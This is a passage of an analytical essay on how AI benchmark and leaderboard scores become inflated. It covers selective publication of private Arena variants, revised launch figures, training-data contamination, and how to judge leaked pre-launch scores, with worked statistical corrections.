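Two identical copies of a Cohere model, entered to measure the benefit of private testing, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about 21 points either side, which implies a standard error of about 11 points, so chance alone could easily produce the 17-point gap. On average, publishing the better of two such scores would inflate the result by about 6 points, and publishing the best of 27 by about 22.

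They also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so at least part of it is probably real.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their figures are inconsistent. They report about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. The first figure would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second would require about 27. The two real variants differed by 38 points, which fits the second figure better, although one pair is weak evidence.

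Luck of this size can't explain Maverick's fall from 2nd to 32nd. In Cohere's experiments, neighbouring models were about 4 points apart. If models near the top are as close together, 30 places correspond to roughly 120 points, several times what luck would add to the best of 27. So the experimental version was very likely much better at winning votes than the model Meta released.

Private testing also gives developers the prompts that Arena users send to their models. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. A developer with many private variants can therefore raise its Arena score by training on these prompts as well as by publishing only the variant that happened to score highest.

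### The Arena's reply and Meta's

The Arena's operators first answered that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that a developer can still see the scores of dozens of variants before choosing which to release. The operators' answer also doesn't fit Maverick, because the version listed was not the one users had.

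A longer reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, says that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. New votes do shrink the part of a score that came from luck, but how quickly depends on whether the site keeps the votes from private testing in the total. Suppose a variant scores highest in private testing after 2,000 votes and keeps those votes. After 2,000 new votes, half of the lucky excess remains, and reducing it to a tenth takes 18,000 new votes in total. Most of the publicity comes at launch, when the excess is largest.

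LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. A developer with ten variants would not get the label, although picking the best of ten already inflates a score by more than three quarters as much as picking the best of 27. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, including that every score be published permanently and that developers test no more than, for example, three variants at a time.

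Meta denied that it had boosted Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle said others couldn't reproduce the results because of differences between cloud services. Hosting can change a score, as Epoch AI's tests of open models showed, but it doesn't explain why Meta entered a different version in the Arena.

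In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, contradicted the denial in an interview with the Financial Times. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had raised its scores by using different versions of the model for different benchmarks. LeCun wasn't a neutral witness, because he was leaving to start his own company and was openly critical of Meta's AI operation, but his account fits the separate version on the Arena.

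Reporting the highest score any variant got on each benchmark inflates scores more than choosing one variant to release. Suppose a developer has five variants whose scores vary independently on each of ten benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Releasing the variant with the best average raises the average score by 0.7 points, because strengths and weaknesses partly cancel. Picking the best variant separately for each benchmark raises it by 2.3 points, and no single model has all the published scores.

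### The scores that changed after Astra's launch

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, shows how many numbers a developer may be able to choose from. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the post and a draft OpenAI had given journalists. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 are Anthropic's models.

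| Result | First figure | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol | 12.2% | 9.4%, then 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% |
| ExploitBench (hacking), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% |
| Coding, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% |
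| HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Astra | 98.6% (draft) | 99.99% |

The changes went in both directions. Astra's mathematics score stayed at 97.6%, while its lead over Fable 5.1 grew from about 10 points to 20 and then settled near 15. But both Anthropic models improved on the health benchmark, and Sol's hacking score doubled.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, scaffold and run, and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of what the available models can do. It said the post's withdrawal had nothing to do with the scores. An engineer at the data company Snorkel AI agreed that last-minute changes are common, and suggested that companies report what they changed in the test.

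Luck alone is a poor explanation for the changes in the hallucination rates. Both models' rates fell together and then returned to exactly their original values, which would be unlikely with new runs. OpenAI more likely switched between two existing sets of results, perhaps from different set-ups. Two Stanford researchers pointed out that the technical documentation barely describes this test and doesn't give the number of items, so outsiders can't check.

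The post discloses one selection rule in a note: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Astra has six effort settings, including no reasoning. Taking the best of six would raise the score by 1.27 run-to-run standard deviations on average if all six performed equally well, but by almost nothing if the highest effort is clearly best.

ARC Prize's results for Astra show both situations. With the Standard harness, maximum effort beat every other setting by more than 3 points, so the rule would select it. With the harness that uses OpenAI's features, most settings scored about the same. Maximum effort scored 98.6%, the figure in OpenAI's draft, while the lower "high" setting scored best, at 99.9%. The final post's figure is almost the same as that best result, so OpenAI may have replaced the score at maximum effort with the best score at any effort level.

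Reporting the highest-scoring setting is legitimate if customers can use that setting. Sol's 11.5% on ExploitBench didn't meet that condition, because it came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. OpenAI told Forlini that it was considering a return to 5.5%.

### Which benchmarks get into an announcement

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks it found, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model.

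Even the most common benchmark, the mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16%. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to advertise their own models, and OpenAI alone had created ten of those it used.

Developers also presented the same test as measuring different abilities. Only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench, a programming test, described it as a test of coding. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI once used it to illustrate "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

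Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks serve more to tell a story of progress than to provide standardised measurements. Their data support the narrower claim that announcements are a poor basis for comparing models. The data don't show how much selection inflates the scores, because nobody outside the companies knows which results stayed unpublished. Some of the variety in benchmarks also has legitimate causes, since the sample includes models for images, audio and video, which need their own tests, and many of the benchmarks were new. The study left out system cards, where developers often publish longer lists of results.

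### A search for gaming across many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, looked for inflation by comparing how capable models appear on the benchmarks their developers advertise with how capable they appear on others. Models should look more capable on the advertised benchmarks if developers train for them or publish only good results on them.

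They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had ever published a score on it. To keep the two groups similar in difficulty, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. This left 9 optimized-for benchmarks, which they compared with the 10 others that had scores for the most models. They estimated the models' capabilities from each group separately, using a shared anchor benchmark to put both estimates on the same scale, and repeated the comparison with different anchors.

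On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicised benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of frontier progress. To see whether chance could explain this, Ho and colleagues randomly split the benchmarks into two groups 100 times for each anchor. The random splits produced differences at least as large fairly often, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37 and an average of 0.22, so they found no statistically significant evidence of gaming.

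With only 19 benchmarks, though, the test could easily miss a sizeable effect. The average p-value implies that random splits produced differences with a standard deviation of roughly 0.10 to 0.16, depending on whether the test counted differences in both directions. The upper end of a 95% interval around 0.12 would then be between 0.3 and 0.4. Inflation of 0.3 equals more than six months of progress and would triple a time horizon predicted from the index. Uneven inflation of 0.55 units, equal to a full year of progress, looks unlikely.

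The method can't detect inflation unless it is uneven across models. In the formula behind the index, a score depends on capability minus difficulty. If every model gained the same amount on the publicised benchmarks, the fit would give those benchmarks a lower difficulty and leave the capability estimates unchanged.

The grouping also makes the comparison less clear, because one published score from one developer was enough to classify a benchmark as publicised for every model. Epoch AI measured some of the scores itself, including those on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. Selective publication can't inflate those scores, although training for the test still could. Even if one company gamed its results heavily, the average over so many models might barely change.

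### How much to take off

A reader who knows how many runs a developer made can subtract the excess in the first table. Developers usually don't report the number of runs, but a rough guess is enough because the excess grows slowly, from 1.2 standard deviations at 5 runs to 2.2 at 50. Subtracting 1.5 to 2 standard deviations is a reasonable correction for heavy selection among runs. This correction isn't needed if the developer averaged several runs.

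The same calculation can show when selection among runs is too small an effect to explain a gap between two scores. If a run's SWE-bench Verified score typically deviates from the average by 1.5 points, choosing the best of ten runs would account for only 2.3 of the 6.6 points between DeepSeek's score for V4 Pro and CAISI's.

Discounts for settings and variants are harder to calculate because the real differences between them are unknown. A fresh test of the released model at a named setting is better than any correction. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes supervised tests on secret questions, with a tamper-proof log of every input and output. The log would also show the number of tries.

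To detect selection among benchmarks, the reader can list the tests that the developer reported for its previous model and those that its rivals report now, then check which are missing from the new announcement. A missing score reveals more when developers routinely publish results on that benchmark. Suppose half of all models would do well on a benchmark, and developers publish 60% of the good results and 34% of the bad ones. The benchmark then appears in 47% of announcements, about as often as AIME 2025 did, and a missing score raises the probability of a bad result only from 50% to 62%.

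A missing score is stronger evidence of a bad result when the developer has reported the same benchmark at every recent launch. If the developer would publish 95% of good results and 50% of bad ones, a missing score raises the chance of a bad result from 50% to 91%. The evidence is weaker if other developers have dropped the benchmark too, perhaps because most new models now score close to 100% on it.

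## What happens to a score when the test questions have leaked?

Even if a developer runs every benchmark once and publishes every result, the scores may be too high because the model saw the questions during training. Evaluators call this contamination. The extra points don't carry over to new questions, so the scores no longer predict how the model will do on them.

Suppose a model would solve 60% of new questions of a certain kind and has memorised the answers to a fifth of a benchmark. It gets all of that fifth right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 68%. More generally, if a model would solve a share p of new questions and has memorised a share m of the test, its score is too high by

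m × (1 − p)

This assumes that the memorised questions are as hard as the others. A strong model gains less from the same leak, because it would have solved most of those questions anyway. If p is 95% instead of 60%, the excess is 1 point instead of 8.

### How test questions reach the training data

Many benchmarks consist of material that was public from the start, such as the original programmers' fixes for the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out that many AI developers train on the open-source projects behind the tasks, and that people discuss the benchmark widely.

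Copies of test questions can also get into training data by mistake. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. One dataset contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The team has since fixed the error.

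The search also found many "semantic duplicates", which pose the same problem in different words or supply the idea needed to solve it. It found at least one for every exercise in the programming test MBPP and for 76% of a set of competition problems from CodeForces. These are minimum figures, because the search covered only 1% of the data from the first stage of training.

A developer that buys training problems may unknowingly buy test questions if the supplier adapted the problems from a benchmark. Testing a model through its developer's servers also gives the developer the questions, which is why ARC Prize wouldn't run its private puzzles on Claude Fable 5. A company that pays for a benchmark may also receive the answers, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath.

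### What a search for matching text misses

Developers usually look for long strings that a test question shares with the training data, such as 13 consecutive words or 50 consecutive characters. These searches miss semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published methods to the duplicates they had found. The best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the methods together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, all the methods together removed 0.6%.

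Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data for leaked questions. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used only public tools to check 513 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Text matching flagged 13.8% of them, and Reddy estimated that contamination added 3 to 5 points to the scores of six models, depending on the category. But without the training data, a match can't show that any of the models trained on that question. The figures for single subjects are also very rough, because the sample averages only nine questions per subject. The 66.7% for philosophy is probably six questions out of nine.

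Even a confirmed match doesn't show how much the score changed. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each had four possible answers and no clue to the right one, so a model that hadn't seen the answer could only guess. Singh trained two copies of a model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared the copies on every task. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and type of task.

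The gains were modest even though each answer appeared 64 times in the training data. In the best case, the copy that had seen the answers got 35.7% right, compared with 25.0% for the copy that hadn't. Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gains. Their size depends on the training settings and on using tasks that nobody can solve by reasoning, so these figures aren't estimates for commercial models.

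### Asking a model to recite the test

A tester without the training data can still check whether a model has memorized a question. OpenAI automated this check for every task in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 the task description, the human-written fix and the tests, then 15 turns to try to get details out of each model under test (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash). One judge model rated how much the tested model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer to it.

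All three models remembered some of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of the description and the exact line of code that fixed the bug. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks produced such strong evidence, so we can't tell from the audit how common exposure was.

A model may have learned from a leaked question even if it can't recite it. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, also warn that later reinforcement learning can hide the signs of this. Conversely, a model that recites a fix perfectly might have been able to work it out without having seen it.

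### Two opposite faults in SWE-bench Verified

The same audit found that some of the hidden tests used to check a model's fix reject correct fixes, which lowers scores. In one task, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description, so a fix that uses another name fails.

OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks and concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular details of the code. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems.

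The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were those its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. A test that rejects correct fixes is one reason a model would fail. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The other 362 tasks probably include few tests that reject correct fixes, since o3 consistently passed them, but they could include tests that are too easy to pass.

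Contamination raises scores and flawed tests lower them, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks without having seen the original fixes, the highest score without contamination would be 83.6%, only three points above the 80.6% that DeepSeek later reported for V4 Pro. A model that has seen the fixes can score higher, because it can reproduce the names and features the tests expect. A capable model that hasn't seen them loses marks on those tasks.

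GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django, a web framework, had introduced the parameter that the tests required. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 because of exposure, that exposure would have added 6.2 points to a score on the full benchmark. This is only a rough estimate of the inflation, because the model may have guessed some of the details, and exposure may also have helped on easier tasks.

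OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro. The same probing found fewer and milder cases of leakage on SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

The most direct check is to give the model new questions of the same difficulty. Suppose it scores 80% on 100 public questions and 70% on 50 private ones. The standard error of the 10-point gap is

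√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/50) = 0.076

or 7.6 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from −5 to 25 points, so the gap doesn't establish contamination, though it doesn't rule out a large effect either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, the evaluator would need about 290 questions in each set.

Adding more questions doesn't help if the private ones are simply harder. METR had a related problem with Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was 40% shorter without the public tasks, possibly because those tasks suited the model's strengths.

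*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of this kind. The researchers commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8k, then the standard test of school arithmetic. People wrote the new problems without help from language models, and the researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers.

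They then checked whether the new problems matched the old ones. When 19 people tried to pick out one new problem from among four old ones, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models that predate GSM8k's publication also did about equally well on both sets.

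The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. For a model that scores around 80%, the difference between its scores on two sets of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size.

The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, but their training data may still have contained the test. By the formula above, a model that can already solve nearly all the problems gains little from memorising some of them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have removed the test from the training data of its largest model alone.

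Leaked questions probably don't explain all of the drops in score. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's text tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on material derived from GSM8k's solutions. A developer can also produce a drop by collecting training problems that resemble the test, or by releasing the checkpoint that scores best on it.

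Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but it can change their difficulty. Xiao and Cheng compared original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. Models that had never trained on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, scored 21 points lower on its reworded version. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted the drop of a model that had not trained on the questions from every other model's drop. After this correction, models that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions scored an average of 19 points higher on the original wording than on the reworded version.

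Comparing scores on the original and reworded questions failed to detect models trained on the reworded ones, because those models did no better on the originals. Adding newly written questions to the comparison revealed them.

Rewording the questions hardly changed the ranking of 47 public models. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. This is reassuring for anyone choosing between models, but these models date from the Llama 3 generation or earlier, and they differ widely in ability, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Comparing rankings also can't detect inflation that every model shares, and neither can the search for gaming by Ho and colleagues.

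### Who had the FrontierMath answers?

OpenAI commissioned 300 of FrontierMath's problems from Epoch AI and owns them. Under their agreement, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's involvement. Epoch AI says it asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only ahead of OpenAI's o3 announcement in December. bruce points out in *bruce's Shortform* that a version of the benchmark's paper dated 20 December thanked OpenAI for its support.

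That acknowledgement didn't mention that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this in January 2025, after the funding caused an argument online. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI's role, although the agreement allowed Epoch AI to tell them an AI company was the sponsor. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

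In the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the benchmark material. According to bruce, OpenAI said it hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders couldn't check this claim because Epoch AI was still preparing a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

Epoch AI later used held-out problems to test GPT-5.4 Pro and described the test in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark, the model solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 held-out problems. The 10-point gap has a standard error of 7.5 points, almost the same as in the invented example.

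On Tier 4, the hardest part, the gap went the other way. The model solved 25% of the 28 problems available to OpenAI and 55% of the 20 that weren't. Leaked answers can't explain a gap in that direction. Epoch AI says neither gap is statistically significant, although the Tier 4 gap comes close, with p = 0.07 by Fisher's exact test.

The sponsor doesn't have the solutions to held-out problems, so its copy of the other solutions can't have directly inflated the score on them. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 42% on the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, with a 95% Wilson interval from 29% to 55%. But OpenAI has the text of those 53 problems, so in principle it could solve them itself or train on similar ones. A solution may also exist elsewhere. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently took a shortcut through one Tier 4 problem by using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about.

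Secret solutions can still be wrong. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of the problems in June 2026. Outsiders can't look for such errors in problems they can't see. Wohnig and colleagues similarly object to private benchmarks in general because readers must trust the owner's choice of questions and scoring.

### Gains that a held-out set can't detect

Training on some of a benchmark's questions can also raise scores on the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Comparing the two halves would therefore not have revealed the contamination. The model did no better on TrueDetective, a related test, which suggests that it had learned to handle MuSR's questions rather than to reason better. But TrueDetective is a weak control because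 the model scored close to chance on it.

About 4 in 10,000 items in the Olmo data were semantic duplicates of test questions. Mixing in duplicates of MuSR questions at that rate raised scores on the held-out MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two generations of the Chinese model Qwen.

This is some of the best evidence from 2026 on the size of the problem, but it doesn't justify taking 10 points off a published score. The effect varied between benchmarks. The search also found no duplicates of MuSR itself in the Olmo data, so the experiment measures the effect such data could have, not their actual effect on Olmo's score.

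Estimates of inflation are much less precise for the leading commercial models, whose training data are secret. GPT-5.4 Pro's results on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath are consistent with inflation of anywhere from zero to about 25 points on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

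## What can be learned from leaked scores of unreleased models?

In the weeks before a launch, a new model's scores may leak in screenshots, stray documents and draft announcements. A reader then has to judge whether the document is real and whether its scores describe the model that customers will get. Four leaks from 2025 and 2026 differed greatly on these two points.

| Model | What leaked | Where from | What followed |
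|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 35% and 45% on Humanity's Last Exam | xAI's documentation | 25.4% alone, 38.6% with tools, 44.4% for a multi-agent version |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | A full table of scores | Google's own server | The same scores at launch |
| DeepSeek V4, early 2026 | 83.7% on SWE-bench Verified | An image on X of unknown origin | 80.6% from DeepSeek, 74% from CAISI |
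| Claude Mythos, March 2026 | Claims without scores | Anthropic's unsecured file store | Confirmation that the model existed, then outside tests |

### Real documents and the wrong configuration

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions on subjects from classics to quantum chemistry. TestingCatalog's *Grok 4 benchmarks leak with 45% score on Humanity Last Exam* reported that xAI documentation listed a score of 35% for the then-unreleased Grok 4, and 45% for a second setting, which the article describes as "with reasoning" in one place and "extra compute" in another. TestingCatalog didn't know whether the figures were results or placeholders.

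xAI launched the model on 9 July. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gives the official scores as 25.4% for the model on its own, 38.6% with tools such as web search, and 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, which sets several agents to work on a problem. The leaked 45% is close to Heavy's score, but Heavy cost $300 a month and the ordinary version $30.

The leaked 35% matches no official score. With 2,500 questions, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so chance can't explain the gap from 25.4% and probably doesn't explain the gap from 38.6%. xAI may have tested an earlier checkpoint with tools, since its developer console listed versions dated 29 June and 2 July. It may also have used fewer questions, which can change the score. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) reports that Heavy scored 50.7% on the questions without images, 6 points more than on the full set.

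TestingCatalog compared the leaked score of 35% with a previous best of 26%, a lead of 9 points. In the official results, Grok 4 led Google's Gemini by about 12 points when both used tools. Without tools, Grok 4 scored slightly lower than Gemini did with them. A reader with only the leaked score and no settings could not have known which comparison to make.

The same leak gave accurate GPQA scores of 87% to 88%. Beebom's *Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Models Set New Benchmark Records* reports official scores of 87.5% for Grok 4 and 88.9% for Heavy. But Gemini 2.5 Pro already had 86.4%, so a guess at a new leading model's score could have been just as close.

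Google's leak was much easier to interpret. BGR's *Gemini 3 Pro Benchmark Scores Leaked Before Launch* (2025) describes how, on 18 November 2025, an X user posted a screenshot from the Gemini 3 Pro model card, along with the address of the Google page that hosted it and an archived copy. Google took the page down. Kellogg's *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (2025) transcribes the card's table of scores, which covered 20 benchmarks and four models.

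BGR warned that Google could still change the scores before launch. The table Google DeepMind published matches the leak for all four models on Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-2, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025 without tools. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* repeats four more of the leaked scores for the new model. The published table also gives a score missing from Kellogg's transcription, 45.8% on Humanity's Last Exam with search and code execution, compared with 37.5% without tools.

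The wording of the Gemini 3 Pro model card changed more than its numbers. In its summary of the tests for harmful manipulation, a mirror of the withdrawn version of Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that the model "did not near alert thresholds". The published version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), states that the model "does not reach alert thresholds", which is a weaker assurance. The counts in the other safety tests, such as 11 of 12 hacking challenges solved, are identical. Google updates its cards from time to time, so it may have made the change after launch.

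The leaked scores matched those published at launch, but this shows only that the document was genuine, because both sets of numbers came from Google. Epoch AI, an outside source, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 93% on GPQA Diamond (91.9% in the leak) and 73% on SWE-bench Verified (76.2% in the leak). On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads Gemini 3 Pro by one point in Google's table but trails it by two in Epoch AI's. With 500 tasks, neither gap is large enough to establish which model is better on the benchmark.

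The most accurate of the four leaks was nearly useless as a forecast because it appeared on the day Google launched the model. Whoever posted the mirror, at 13:16 Central European Time, expected the official card to replace it within hours. A document that is nearly ready for publication tends to have the final numbers, but a leak at that stage reveals them only shortly before the official release.

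### A draft with nothing to check

Anthropic's leak came earlier in the process. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. One was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing software and confirmed that it was testing a new model with early customers.

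The document was therefore certainly real. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) adds that there were two versions, differing only in the model's name. The "Capybara" version still had "Claude Mythos" in its subtitle, which someone had forgotten to change.

The draft contained very little evidence of capability, though. Anthropic wrote that the model got "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, but the reported passages give no scores. Depending on the test, gains of 5 and 30 points could both count as dramatic, so no later measurement could prove the claim wrong. Anthropic also told Fortune (2026) that the files were "early drafts of content considered for publication", and companies revise such drafts.

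One claim, that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", was specific enough to test. The model's later success in AISI's simulated network attack supports it, but the early checkpoint's near tie with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, counts against it. Whether the claim was true depends on what date "currently" refers to and which checkpoint Anthropic had in mind.

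### Is 99.4% a possible score?

The DeepSeek image had no known source and was unconfirmed. BestHub's *DeepSeek V4 Benchmark Leak Fuels Talk of a New Coding King* describes a screenshot on X in which V4 scored 83.7% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9% and GPT-5.2 at 80.0%. The screenshot also listed a V4 score of 99.4% on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest with 30 problems. Critics called that score impossible because the two highest possible scores were 119 out of 120 (99.2%) and 120 out of 120 (100%).

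The idea behind this objection is sound. A model that makes k attempts at each of N problems can score only whole multiples of

100%/(N × k)

With one attempt at 30 problems, the steps are 3.3 points apart, and nothing lies between 96.7% and 100%. The critics' figure of 120 fits four attempts at each problem. But nobody knew how many attempts lay behind the image, and other numbers give other scores:

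| Attempts per problem | Possible scores nearest to 99.4% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% and 100% |
| 4 | 99.2% and 100% |
| 6 | 99.4% (179 of 180) |
| 8 | 99.2% and 99.6% |
| 16 | 99.4% (477 of 480) |
| 32 | 99.4% (954 of 960) |

The objection fails because a score of 99.4% is possible with six attempts per problem, and also with 16 or 32, which are common choices for a short contest.

The image's main score has the same oddity, although the critics BestHub quotes didn't mention it. One pass through the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified gives a multiple of 0.2 points, so a model would have to solve 418.5 tasks to score 83.7%. The 80.9% that Anthropic published for Opus 4.5 would likewise require 404.5. An average over several runs can produce either score. The genuine Gemini table also includes a score of 76.3% for GPT-5.1, which is impossible in one pass at 500 tasks but matches 364 solved out of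 477 tasks, the number OpenAI had used for some earlier models.

The check can conclusively rule out a score only when the leak also states the number of items and attempts. Even those numbers don't help on a large test, because the possible scores are too close together. With 2,500 questions they are 0.04 percentage points apart, so any percentage with one decimal place is possible.

Testing the released model didn't settle the matter either. LayerLens' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AIME 2026* reports 96.7%, or 29 problems out of 30. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 83% to 99.4%, so it just reaches the number in the image. LayerLens' *DeepSeek V4 Flash on AIME 2026* reports the same score for V4 Pro's sibling model, but ties are bound to be common on a test with so few possible results.

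### Who could have run the test?

A stronger objection concerns the image's scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems are mostly secret. According to BestHub, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, replied that DeepSeek V4 had not been evaluated on those problems.

BestHub, which republishes summaries of other articles, gives a garbled version of the reply, in which Sevilla says that only OpenAI and the DeepSeek team can see the problems. That can't be right, because Epoch AI runs models on Tier 4 itself. "DeepSeek" is probably a slip for "Epoch AI".

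If Sevilla did deny it, DeepSeek had no obvious way to obtain the Tier 4 scores in the image. This also makes the other rows less credible, because they have the same unknown author. Someone could have added a false row to a real table, but they could have invented the other rows just as easily.

True details elsewhere in a leak don't show that its scores are real. The screenshot also listed a context of 1 million tokens for V4, which is the amount of text it could take in at once. DeepSeek was openly testing a model with that capacity in its app at the time, so a forger could have copied the figure.

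### Close guesses

DeepSeek's official score of 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified was about 3 points below the score in the leaked image, so someone who forgets CAISI's score of 74% might think the leak was roughly right.

But the leading models were already at 80% to 81%, and V4 was rumoured to beat them. A forger who picked a number at random between 80% and 85% would have had a 74% chance of landing at least as close to the official score as 83.7% did. Since a sensible guess would probably have come as close, the near miss is no evidence that anyone had run the test.

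When there are several rumours, it is even more likely that one will be close to the official score. Verdent's *DeepSeek V4* describes a different screenshot, from Discord, with the words "DeepSeek V4 beats Claude at 80.9% SWE-bench." That figure is only 0.3 points from the official score, but it is also exactly Claude Opus 4.5's score, so the message may not have contained a score for DeepSeek at all.

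Repeating a leaked score adds no evidence unless the outlet repeating it has its own source. On 1 March, La Opinión's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) reported that V4 was estimated to score 90% on HumanEval, compared with 88% for "Claude" and 82% for GPT-4. BestHub had already listed about 90% on HumanEval among the figures in the earlier post. The newspaper didn't specify the test set-up or the version of Claude, and GPT-4 was by then three years old.

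### Who gains from the number?

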